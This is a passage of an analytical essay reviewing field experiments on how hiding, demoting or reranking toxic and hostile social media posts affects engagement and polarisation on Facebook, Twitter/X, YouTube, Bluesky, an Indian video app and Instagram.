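When Facebook strongly demoted posts that users called "bad for the world", people opened the site less often, but the published account gives no figures for the lost visits or the bad posts avoided. Field experiments have since measured both. One team hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, an economist replaced the personalised feed of an Indian app with random posts, and another team moved hostile political posts up or down on X.

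### Hiding toxic posts and comments

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 American users in July 2022, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and gave them a browser extension. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. It then hid toxic text on all three sites from 391 of them for six weeks, without telling them. The recruitment material did not mention toxicity.

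A classifier scored each post, comment and reply from 0 to 1, estimating the fraction of human raters who would call the text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. (Jiménez-Durán gives the threshold as 0.2 in a later summary in ProMarket.) This removed 6.6 per cent of the content the platforms would have shown and lowered the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73 per cent. The platforms' algorithms did not react, because the extension changed the page only after it had loaded.

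| Change caused by hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9.2% | −1.5%* | −6.8% |
| Posts and comments offered | −23% | 0%* | −5%* |
| Advertisements offered | −27% | −5.7%* | Not measured |
| Clicks to open a post's comments | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of what users wrote | −30% | −25% | −46%* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

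"Offered" includes the items the extension hid, so hiding them can't by itself lower the figures in these rows. The losses are small, at 1.3 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.6 on YouTube.

Users' own likes and posts fell by about 10 per cent on Facebook, though this was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and did not change significantly on Twitter. There is stronger evidence that users opened posts' comments less often, on both sites. Twitter's staff would have missed this fall if they had judged the intervention by likes and posts alone. Opening comments is private, whereas a like is visible to others and may look like an endorsement, so people can be drawn to an ugly argument without liking it.

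The engagement loss was larger among people whose feeds were initially more toxic than average, and it stayed about the same from week to week. But the overall result is less certain than the paper's small margins of error suggest. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues allowed for each person behaving similarly from day to day, the effect on their combined engagement index was significant only at the 10 per cent level, though the Facebook result held up better.

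The experiment also removed text that was not toxic. When the extension hid a comment, it hid the visible replies beneath it, and on Twitter it hid every later reply in the thread. Some of the lost engagement may therefore come from missing conversations. The control group saw everything, and hiding the same number of harmless posts from it would have made the comparison cleaner. The team responds that the mix of topics hardly changed, with no significant effect on 24 of 26 categories, and that the 2020 experiment on like-minded content altered Facebook feeds without reducing time spent.

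The extension also delayed each item while checking it, typically by 0.4 seconds, which may have bothered users. The AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026) describes a follow-up on Facebook that tests this. The researchers expect no effect but plan to adjust the original findings if they find one.

### Curiosity, and why engagement can rise without welfare

People used the cleaner sites less, but they may not have liked them less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. The researchers recorded who clicked to read the comments, which took time and earned participants no extra money. They also asked each person how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in a future task.

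People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 per cent. This supports the view that toxicity itself attracts attention, since nobody in the survey had a personalised feed to disrupt. People found hateful posts less entertaining than similar neutral ones and seemed to want more money to read them, though the evidence on payment is only suggestive. Profanity made no difference to how much money they wanted, and they found profane posts more entertaining than milder versions.

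The category "toxic" includes both material that people click on but would rather avoid and material that they click on and enjoy, such as profanity. Hiding either kind reduces engagement, but the case for hiding profanity is much weaker.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, give the economic reason why a platform might show harmful material anyway. It pays when the harm and the user's time are complements, meaning that more of one makes people want more of the other. A toy version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let a user's benefit from spending t minutes on a site with h toxic posts be

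benefit = (10 + h) × t − t²/2 − 15h

Each toxic post makes every minute a little more gripping but also does a fixed harm of 15. The user can't control the number of toxic posts, h, and stays for the number of minutes that maximises welfare, t = 10 + h. With no toxic posts, the user stays for 10 minutes and gets welfare of 50. With one, the user stays for 11 minutes and gets 60.5 − 15 = 45.5. The toxic post raises time spent by 10 per cent and lowers welfare by 9 per cent, even though the user makes the best available choice in both cases.

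A site that sells advertising by the minute earns more with the toxic post, while a site that charges a subscription earns less because the most it can charge drops from 50 to 45.5. In the published model, subscriptions likewise remove the incentive to show harmful content, provided there are no network effects, which make a site more valuable to each user when others use it.

The field experiment doesn't establish whether participants were better off. A final survey found no significant change in well-being or in what people would pay to keep the extension for another month, but only about half of the participants answered it.

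### Replacing personalised ranking with random posts

Unlike the extension studies, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) had a platform's cooperation. "TipTop", a pseudonym, is a TikTok-like Indian service with about 200 million users, and its algorithm ranks posts to maximise time spent. TipTop replaced personalised ranking with a random selection of posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while another 6 million kept the usual feed. In an earlier draft, Kalra (2024) reported 5 million users in total, but the 2025 total of 8 million also appears in a 2026 talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*. The main percentages are the same in both drafts.

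"Toxic" posts here are political posts that a Google classifier scores as abusive. Kalra uses these scores to identify verbal attacks on India's Muslim minority, a narrower and more hostile category than rude comments.

| Posts viewed in a month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts, average user | 19 | 14 | −27% |
| Toxic posts, users who had seen the most before | 38 | 19 | −49% |
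| Toxic posts, users who had seen the fewest before | 10 | 13 | +30% |
| All posts, average user | 247 | 212 | −14% |

Time on the platform fell by 35 per cent, much more than the number of posts did. People with the random feed evidently spent less time on each post, probably because more of what they saw bored them.

On average, TipTop users saw about 1.4 times as many toxic posts with personalised ranking as with a random feed (19 against 14). As a share of everything they viewed, toxic posts were about 1.2 times as common (7.7 per cent against 6.5). The effect was reversed for users who had shown little interest in such posts, who saw fewer of them with personalised ranking than with the random feed.

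Kalra attributes the fall in exposure mainly to reduced use by people with a strong interest in toxic posts. Based on the published averages, reduced use seems to explain only about half of the fall. If the toxic share had stayed at 7.7 per cent, the average user would have seen about 16 toxic posts among the 212 they viewed, but saw 14. The users with the highest previous exposure viewed 23 per cent fewer posts overall, which alone would have reduced the number of toxic posts they saw from 38 to 29, but they saw 19. The 23 per cent may leave out people who quit altogether, in which case reduced use explains more.

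Those heavy viewers shared 34 per cent fewer toxic posts, a smaller fall than in the number they saw. Across all users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing one rose by 18 per cent, though the average falls in shares (20 per cent) and views imply a rise nearer 10 per cent. Kalra takes this as evidence that people seek out what they like when the algorithm stops supplying it. Another possibility is that some people share about two toxic posts a month whether they see 38 or 19. Either way, sharing depends only partly on exposure. In Kalra's model of user behaviour, a 1 per cent cut in toxic posts seen reduces toxic posts shared by 0.16 per cent.

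A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups.

### Moving hostile political posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered posts in participants' X feeds without removing any. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw.

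The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven of re-ranking, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, raising exposure by 23 per cent.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The rating rose by 2.1 degrees when they saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 when they saw more, with similar effects for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. In surveys placed inside the feed, participants also reported less anger when they saw fewer hostile posts and more anger when they saw more, a change of about 5 points on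 a 100-point scale in each case. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

The margins of error are wide, with a 95 per cent range for the warming effect of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, a 23 per cent increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91 per cent cut. One reason may be that the added posts were stronger, since ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that they scored higher for hostility. Still, the result contrasts with the null result of the 2020 chronological-feed experiment on Facebook, which changed many things about the feed at once.

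The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reported no significant change in visits to X, time spent there, likes or reposts. Coverage of the published version differs. According to ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes the drop in engagement as slight.

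The test was lenient for X because the researchers had told participants to use the site every day. Participants might scroll less, but they were unlikely to stop visiting.

In the preprint, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds in general, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement. Replacing them with non-political posts might reduce engagement more.

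### The price of a cut in exposure

The last column of this table compares the experiments by showing the engagement lost for each 10 per cent cut in harmful exposure. This is the percentage of engagement lost divided by the percentage of harmful exposure avoided, multiplied by 10.

| Experiment and measure | Harmful exposure avoided | Engagement lost | Lost per 10% avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding toxic text: time on Facebook | 73% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
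| Hiding toxic text: time on YouTube | 73% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Hiding toxic text: time on Twitter | 73% | 1.5%* | 0.2% |
| Hiding toxic text: advertisements on Facebook | 73% | 27% | 3.7% |
| Random feed on TipTop: posts viewed | 27% | 14% | 5.2% |
| Random feed on TipTop: time | 27% | 35% | 13% |
| Moving hostile posts down on X: visits | 91% | 2.6%* | 0.3% |

\* Not statistically significant. The 73 per cent is the average for all three sites.

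Random delivery on TipTop reduced the time users spent by about ten times as much as hiding toxic text did on Facebook. This is unsurprising, since a random feed discards everything the ranking does well to fix one fault. Proposals to ban personalised feeds should take this into account. If the aim is to reduce hateful posts, targeting them directly looks likely to lose far less engagement. Kalra's own simulations also support mixing personalised and diversified feeds, which would reduce the spread of toxic posts with less risk of losing users.

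The smaller differences in the table are much less reliable. The 95 per cent range for time on Twitter runs from a loss of nearly 10 per cent to a gain of nearly 7 per cent, so hiding toxic text may have reduced time there as much as it did on Facebook.

The data also give a rough estimate of the advertising revenue lost per toxic item. On Facebook, the extension hid about 3.5 items per person per day, and people saw 2.3 fewer advertisements. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand advertisements, Facebook lost about 1.5 cents per person per day, or 0.4 cents for each toxic item hidden. Kalra calculates that TipTop's users saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts for every rupee of lost advertising revenue, which is about half a US cent per post. The two figures are similar only because advertisers pay much more to reach Americans. At American advertising prices, the random feed would have lost many times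 as much revenue per post.

Each of these ratios is an average over one large change, so it doesn't show how much engagement a small change would lose. The ratio also seems to vary with the size of the change, since the weaker demotion in Facebook's "bad for the world" tests did not measurably reduce visits. A sensible platform would start with the posts that harm users most and engage them least. None of the three experiments tested several strengths of the same intervention, though those results would be the most useful to someone choosing a threshold.

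### What short trials leave out

The trials lasted weeks, but platforms care whether users stay for years. Hiding toxic posts might lower activity at first and raise it in the long run, the reverse of what happened when Facebook relaxed its quality penalties for a test group. Suppose 2 per cent of a platform's users quit each month, so the average user stays for 50 months. If a cleaner feed reduces the time each user spends per month by 5 per cent but lowers the quitting rate to 1.9 per cent, the average stay rises to 52.6 months, which makes up for the lost time. In a six-week trial with 400 people in the cleaner-feed group, the lower rate would keep less than one extra person from quitting. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could not have detected that improvement or a similar change for the worse.

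Advertisers didn't know about the extension, so they couldn't react to it. If a whole platform became less toxic, they might pay more for each advertisement. Facebook would need to raise its price by more than a third to make up for showing 27 per cent fewer advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers are so sensitive. They cite research in which advertisers did not know that their advertisements appeared beside misinformation, and they point out that Twitter's prices recovered after many advertisers raised concerns about Elon Musk's takeover. However, Twitter's price per thousand impressions fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023 before reaching $2.23 in 2024. That 61 per cent drop was about ten times the 6 per cent reduction in advertisements shown on Twitter with the less toxic feed, though much else about Twitter changed in 2023.

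Trials on individual users also do not measure what happens when everyone's feed changes. Participants who saw less toxic text wrote 25 to 30 per cent less of it, so their friends and followers would have seen less too. If all users responded to the same degree, hiding 10 per cent of toxic text would eventually reduce exposure by about 15 per cent, or by about 12 per cent with the weaker response in Kalra's model. Engagement might then fall further, since people would see even less of the material that had kept them scrolling. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which reports on redesigned feeds that kept use roughly steady for six months, adds that browser extensions do not cover phones, where most people use social media. In the toxic-text experiment, participants did an estimated 56 per cent of their Facebook browsing and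 61 per cent of their Twitter browsing on a computer. They did not seem to turn to their phones to make up for the hidden text, at least on Twitter, where they also posted less from the mobile app.

Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day, or 22 per cent, on 38 tracked sites where the extension hid nothing, almost all of it on other social media such as Reddit. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube together lost about 2.3 minutes a day, so most of that time may have gone to rivals.

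For the users, this undid little of the benefit. Even if the other sites were as toxic as the original three, total exposure would still have fallen by about 70 per cent. TipTop's users may have lost more of the benefit. Those who had seen the most toxic posts told Kalra that they were spending more time on other apps, and about half of the fall in exposure came from people viewing fewer posts. If they viewed the same number of posts elsewhere instead, with the same toxic share as before, the 27 per cent reduction would shrink to about 13 per cent.

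If the 1.8 minutes moved to other sites only because those sites still showed toxic content, platforms that all hid it would together lose about half a minute a day, or 1 per cent of the time people spent on the three sites. A company that acts alone might lose more than the experiment suggests, because the extension hid toxic content on three of the largest sites at once, so someone bored with Facebook could not find the usual arguments on Twitter. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would accept the loss from acting together. Kalra concludes that regulators should set rules for all platforms at once.

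## Bluesky, Facebook, Reddit and X: feeds redesigned to reduce hostility

The extension that hid toxic text and the one that moved hostile posts on X each changed how much of one kind of material people saw in a platform's own feed. In autumn 2024, around the US presidential election, two groups of academics tested rankings that also promoted posts the researchers considered better. One group ran its test on Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders write feeds for its users. The other used a browser extension to alter feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X.

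### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They randomly assigned each user to one of three feeds for eight weeks, five or six of which fell before the election.

Unlike X's "Following" tab, the chronological feed drew on posts from across Bluesky, so its content was close to the platform's average.

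The engagement-based feed imitated the ranking on large platforms. It collected the posts with the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and the past week, then picked those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before.

The researchers' own design, "diversified extremity", also favoured posts that the user was likely to engage with. Among posts about politics and social issues, however, it demoted toxic ones and those by "super posters", accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours. It also promoted constructive ones, which make specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect. Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google, scored posts for toxicity and constructiveness.

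In a pilot, the team scored each post with this formula:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)) / (P(toxic) + P(constructive))

The multiplier ranges from 0.965 for a purely toxic post to 1.02 for a purely constructive one, so the formula changes the ranking only slightly. A constructive post needs about 690 likes to rank equally with a toxic one that has 1,000. Toxic posts made up 2.9 per cent of all Bluesky posts, but 4.3 per cent of the top posts when the team ranked by likes alone and 2.8 per cent with the formula. The formula seemed to cancel the amplification of toxic posts, though the difference in a list of 250 is three or four posts.

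### What Bluesky users saw, and what they did

In the main experiment, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content the most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* puts the increase at roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, relative to the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 per cent may be for moral outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political, so even a 57.3 per cent increase would make well over a third of the engagement feed political.

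The election may not be the only reason the effect grew. Posts, likes and follows on Bluesky rose more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X. In a sample of active accounts, those who had joined since September expressed slightly more moral outrage than older users, though they were no more toxic.

Political content and moral outrage are not harmful in themselves. Toxic content comes closer, and the engagement feed showed more of that too. Brady and colleagues found that, at its peak, the toxic share was 15.8 per cent among posts from accounts the user did not follow, which reached the feed because they were popular across Bluesky, and 10.0 per cent among posts from followed accounts. Platform-wide popularity therefore seems to bring in more toxic material than a user's own network does. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the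 ranking, since people can avoid following accounts they find unpleasant.

The redesigned feed reduced toxic posts and moral outrage compared with the engagement feed. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only reducing the influence of extreme users. But the ranking formula penalises toxic posts about politics, so part of the reduction follows from the design. One of the journal's referees similarly objected that the result was closer to a check that the algorithm worked than to a finding.

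The redesigned feed also showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although it was meant to promote it. According to Brady's reply to the referees, about a tenth of the posts classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically a reasoned argument with an angry sentence attached, and engagement ranking favoured these mixed posts. Super posters also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other users, on average, so moving their posts down removed some of both.

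Users on the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more of the contentious material they were seeing. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with it. The engagement that raised these posts in the feed came mostly from people outside the study. A small minority of users can raise posts in everyone else's feeds when a ranking counts popularity across the whole platform.

This null result does not rule out large effects. When a referee asked what effect sizes the study could exclude, Brady calculated that for most kinds of content it excluded only falls of more than about 50 to 70 per cent and rises of more than about 100 to 175 per cent. The engagement feed could therefore have increased people's own use of such content by half without the study detecting it.

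Before the election, users of the engagement feed saw more toxic posts than users of the chronological feed, but their estimate of the share of Bluesky posts that were toxic was 3.75 percentage points lower. Both groups overestimated the share by roughly 30 points. Asking people in surveys how much harmful content is on a platform is evidently a poor substitute for counting it.

### Did people like the redesigned Bluesky feed?

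After the election, people with the redesigned feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The survey scale covered whether they looked forward to using the site and planned to keep using it after the study. Logins per week did not differ significantly between the feeds. Dropout was lowest with the redesigned feed, at 17.2 per cent, compared with 19.7 for the engagement feed and 21.8 for the chronological feed, but the differences in dropout could easily be due to chance.

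Brady concludes that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users may be overstated. The login data add little support, because the researchers required participants to log in twice a day. Even with that requirement, the 95 per cent range after the election runs from about 3.2 fewer logins a week on the redesigned feed than on the engagement feed to 2.1 more. If participants logged in the agreed 14 times a week, 3.2 fewer logins would be a drop of more than a fifth. The login count also doesn't show how long anyone stayed.

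The enjoyment result is more useful, but it only shows that the redesigned feed beat an engagement feed built by the same academics. A company like Meta has had years to tune its ranking and has far more data about each user. An experiment on existing commercial feeds was a harder test, and its results were less encouraging.

### Five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings from September 2024 to February 2025. Three had won a competition for researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The 9,386 participants installed a Chrome extension that sent the posts in their feeds to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts and returned the new feed. The server delayed every feed by half a second, including the control group's, so slower loading can't explain the differences between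 groups.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected side | Not significant |
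| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The combined effect narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the rankings reversed about two and a half years of growth.

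They compare the result with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down on X. But that figure measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the new experiment's 1.5 degrees came from people becoming cooler towards their own. Someone who dislikes both parties equally counts as less polarised, but it isn't obvious that they are better off.

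Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, support for partisan violence or empathy with the other side. They didn't improve knowledge of the news either, even when the ranking added news. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the polarisation result is significant at the 5 per cent level but apparently not at the 1 per cent level. Testing ten outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, so this evidence is suggestive, although it is stronger because the estimates for all five rankings point the same way.

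### "Without sacrificing engagement"

The study is subtitled *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*. In its combined results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If each figure is an average over all participants, total time on the three sites fell by about 15 seconds per person per day.

That is very little, but the subtitle isn't accurate for Facebook or Reddit, where the new rankings did reduce use. In the study that hid toxic text on Facebook, use fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2 per cent. If participants here used Facebook as much as participants in that study, 0.37 minutes would be a loss of 2 to 3 per cent, which a company with Facebook's revenue would notice. The study of the new rankings did not measure advertisements, and a software fault prevented the researchers from reporting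 their planned engagement rate (likes, shares and so on per post seen).

The gain on X suggests that its ranking was not as good as possible at holding people's attention. If it had been, any change should have reduced the time they spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to become better for society without becoming worse for business. One possible reason for the gain is that X was then giving a lot of weight to predicted replies, a weighting that its former head of product later blamed for filling the feed with ragebait.

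The combined results hide some differences between the rankings. With most of them, including the two that significantly reduced polarisation, users appear to have spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. Diverse Approval was the exception, with no significant loss of time on Facebook or Reddit but a significant loss on X. So none of the five rankings has been shown to reduce polarisation while keeping use steady on all three sites.

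Each participant also got the new ranking on every site at once, so the experiment can't show which site's feed reduced polarisation. Facebook's feed may have produced most of the reduction, while participants spent the extra time on X. A company deciding whether to adopt one of these rankings would want to know how much its own users would benefit and how much it would lose.

Stray and colleagues argue that they underestimate the benefits because the rankings changed only on desktop computers, and participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. This is probably right, but the same argument applies to the loss of time on Facebook. If half of people's use was on phones and the effects are proportional, extending the rankings to phones would double both that loss and the fall in polarisation. People may also have moved from the less gripping feed on their computers to the usual one on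 their phones, in which case the platform lost less time than the study recorded and users avoided less hostility.

Participants also reported worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions about the previous two weeks. This change is larger than the one in polarisation, and the evidence for it is stronger. The decline came mainly from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their expectations contradicted, and that both rankings replaced political posts that users may have valued with posts from unfamiliar accounts.

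Add News was among the best rankings for reducing polarisation and the worst for users' experience. The case for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is stronger because it reduced polarisation by about as much without a significant fall in reported experience. It is also easier to adopt because it only reorders posts the platform has already selected.

Six months is much longer than most such trials last. Stray and colleagues think it was long enough for people to settle into new habits, because users usually adjust to a ranking change within about three months. But early results were misleading in Facebook's test of weaker quality penalties, which suggests that effects on whether users stay can take longer to appear.

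### Ranking by what both sides approve of

Several of these designs are forms of bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that win approval from groups that usually disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 4 per cent of Republicans like an attack on a Republican senator, while 25 per cent of each party like a story about neighbours rebuilding after a flood. A feed that ranks posts by the average of the two parties' figures would put the attack first, by 32 per cent to 25. A feed personalised for Democrats would favour it even more strongly. A simple bridging rule ranks each post by the lower of its two figures, so the flood story would come first, by 25 per cent to 4.

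One way to apply the idea is to count the approval that posts receive from each group, which requires knowing roughly who belongs to which. Diverse Approval instead asks a language model whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Uprank Bridging is more indirect and looks for compassion, curiosity and reasoning in the text, on the assumption that such posts bring people together. The text-based methods can rank a post before anyone has reacted to it, but they depend on the classifier's estimate of what people like.

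The evidence for bridging on its own is modest. Neither Diverse Approval nor Uprank Bridging significantly reduced polarisation, and Uprank Bridging appeared to reduce it only when toxic posts were also moved down. The two Uprank rankings did not differ significantly, so these results do not establish that the toxic penalty made the difference.

A laboratory experiment gave similarly mixed results. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a miniature platform built for the study. Nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments on political and social topics. About 1,000 others reported their beliefs before and after seeing feeds assembled from these posts.

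People found high-engagement posts interesting and insightful, but those posts tended to leave them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs. Bridging-based ranking brought people closer together on some topics but not others, as did an "intelligence-based" ranking, which promoted posts expected to make a group's beliefs more accurate. The intelligence-based ranking worked best on questions with an objective answer. Participants saw a feed only once and had no other app to go to, so the experiment does not show whether they would have come back.

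Bridging also addresses only some harmful content. A fake cancer cure could be popular with both parties, as could an insult to a minority that neither likes. A platform that ranked posts by approval across parties would promote both unless it had a separate rule against them.

### Language models as rankers

Until recently, feeds like these were hard to build. Piccardi and colleagues explain that a ranking that favours genuine political debate should polarise people less than one that favours demagoguery, but that researchers struggled to build a working intervention based on this idea. Like counts can't distinguish debate from demagoguery, and removing all political posts removes the genuine debate too. A language model can identify posts that fit a written definition. Challenging Stereotypes, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find posts in which liberals support typically conservative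 views, or conservatives support typically liberal ones.

The Bluesky team saw the advantage when it compared its classifiers with human coders. Its classifier for posts about social groups, which had been trained on lists of words, agreed with the coders 62 per cent of the time, on a sample where guessing would get about half right. A language model given a definition and some examples agreed with them 80 per cent of the time. The examples came from the posts used for the test, so the true figure may be lower.

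Re-ranking this way can delay the feed, because the model has to process every candidate post before the user sees the page. On Facebook, Stray and colleagues had to process the first 10 posts and then another 35, because waiting for a full set of 50 would have left users looking at an empty screen.

Labelling errors are a bigger problem, because a ranking built on a bad label promotes the wrong posts everywhere. Stray and colleagues dropped a "nuance" classifier from their two Uprank rankings after finding that it mostly measured comment length. They also dropped the classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which kept flagging constructive posts. The Bluesky supplement's examples of toxic posts include one by someone swearing with delight after finding a better interface for Blender, a 3D graphics program. Bluesky's redesigned feed would have left this post alone because it isn't political,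 but a stricter platform might have ranked it much lower.

It is still unclear how much hostility the five rankings removed for each minute by which they reduced use. The researchers recorded 196 million items that participants saw but have left the analysis of those items' toxicity to a companion study. Without that analysis, the rankings can't be compared directly with hiding toxic text or with TipTop's random feed.

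### When harmless recommendations increase harm

All of these rankings score posts one at a time, as do the filters that remove harmful posts. If recommendations change what people like, even a system that never recommends a harmful item can increase how many harmful items people see, because people also find things for themselves.

A small model is enough to prove this. Let r be the share of a user's viewing that comes from recommendations, none of them harmful. The user finds the rest through searches, links and profile pages, and on day t a share x_t of it is harmful. Some recommendations are harmless but close to harmful material, such as furious political clips that stop short of calling for violence. If these make up a share q of recommendations, the user's taste changes according to

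x_(t+1) = (1 − a) × x_t + a × g × q

where g is the strength of the pull towards harmful material and a is the speed of the change. The taste stops moving when x equals g × q, so in the long run

harmful share of everything seen = (1 − r) × g × q

The filter has cut the harmful share of recommendations to zero, but it does not change q. If the user's initial taste was below g × q, total exposure rises.

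Suppose a third of viewing comes from recommendations, g is 0.1 and q is 0.3. Then 3 per cent of what the user finds alone is harmful, and harmful items make up 2 per cent of everything seen. If the platform then tunes its recommendations for engagement, and q rises to 0.5 because the furious clips do well, the harmful share of everything seen rises to 3.3 per cent, an increase of two thirds. An audit of the recommendations would find no harmful items before or after the change.

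Whether an experiment would detect this depends partly on how fast the change happens. If a is 0.02 a day, a one-week trial would capture about 13 per cent of the eventual shift, the eight-week trial on Bluesky about 68 per cent and a six-month trial about 97 per cent. Researchers would also need data from searches and profile pages, where the added harm appears in the model, but the records from Facebook, Reddit and X cover only what people saw in algorithmic feeds.

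It is uncertain whether tastes shift in this way. The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations did not drift towards extreme videos, but they couldn't have shown this effect because bots have no tastes to change. The best evidence that tastes can shift is that people who switched to X's ranked feed began to follow activists they had seen there. Those activists' posts were not necessarily harmful, though, and following an account is very different from acquiring a taste for violent threats.

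If the effect is real, changing the mix of harmless posts could matter as much as removing harmful ones. In the example, lowering q from 0.5 back to 0.3 reduces total exposure from 3.3 to 2 per cent. If 1 per cent of the platform's recommendations were then harmful, total exposure would be 2.3 per cent, which is still lower than with a perfect filter and q at 0.5. This assumes that the few harmful recommendations do not themselves change the user's tastes.

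## Instagram and TikTok: harmful material shown to teenagers and new accounts

The experiments on Facebook, X and Bluesky mostly report effects on the average user, which can hide a small group who see a lot of harmful content. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube panel, a handful of people accounted for most of the time spent on extremist channels. On Instagram and TikTok, the main worry is teenagers who already feel bad and whose feeds fill up with posts about dieting, sadness or self-harm.

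Suppose harmful items make up 30 per cent of the feed for 1 per cent of a platform's users and 0.2 per cent for everyone else, and each person watches 300 videos a day.

| Group | Harmful share of feed | Harmful videos per person per day | Share of all harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily exposed 1% | 30% | 90 | 60% |
| Other 99% | 0.2% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Average user | 0.5% | 1.5 | |

A platform where everybody saw 1.5 harmful videos a day would have the same average but would probably do less damage, since most people can shrug off one extreme diet video but perhaps not ninety. The average is also a poor target, because halving the harmful content in ordinary users' feeds would lower it by 20 per cent without helping anyone in the heavily exposed group. Trials of the usual size are too small to show what happens to that group. The trial that hid toxic text had 742 participants, so it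 would have included about seven people from such a group.

Exposure to eating-disorder content on Instagram may be similarly uneven. *Designing for Disorder* (2022), a report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, describes a network of 90,000 accounts that promote eating disorders. These accounts had 20 million followers, perhaps 1 in 75 Instagram users. The follower count gives an idea of how many people are at risk, but not of how much of their feed the material takes up.

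### What Meta found about teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

Meta researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and sampled the posts those teenagers had seen over three months. They were looking for "eating disorder adjacent" content. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), citing an internal document, defines this as posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged people's body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules allow such posts.

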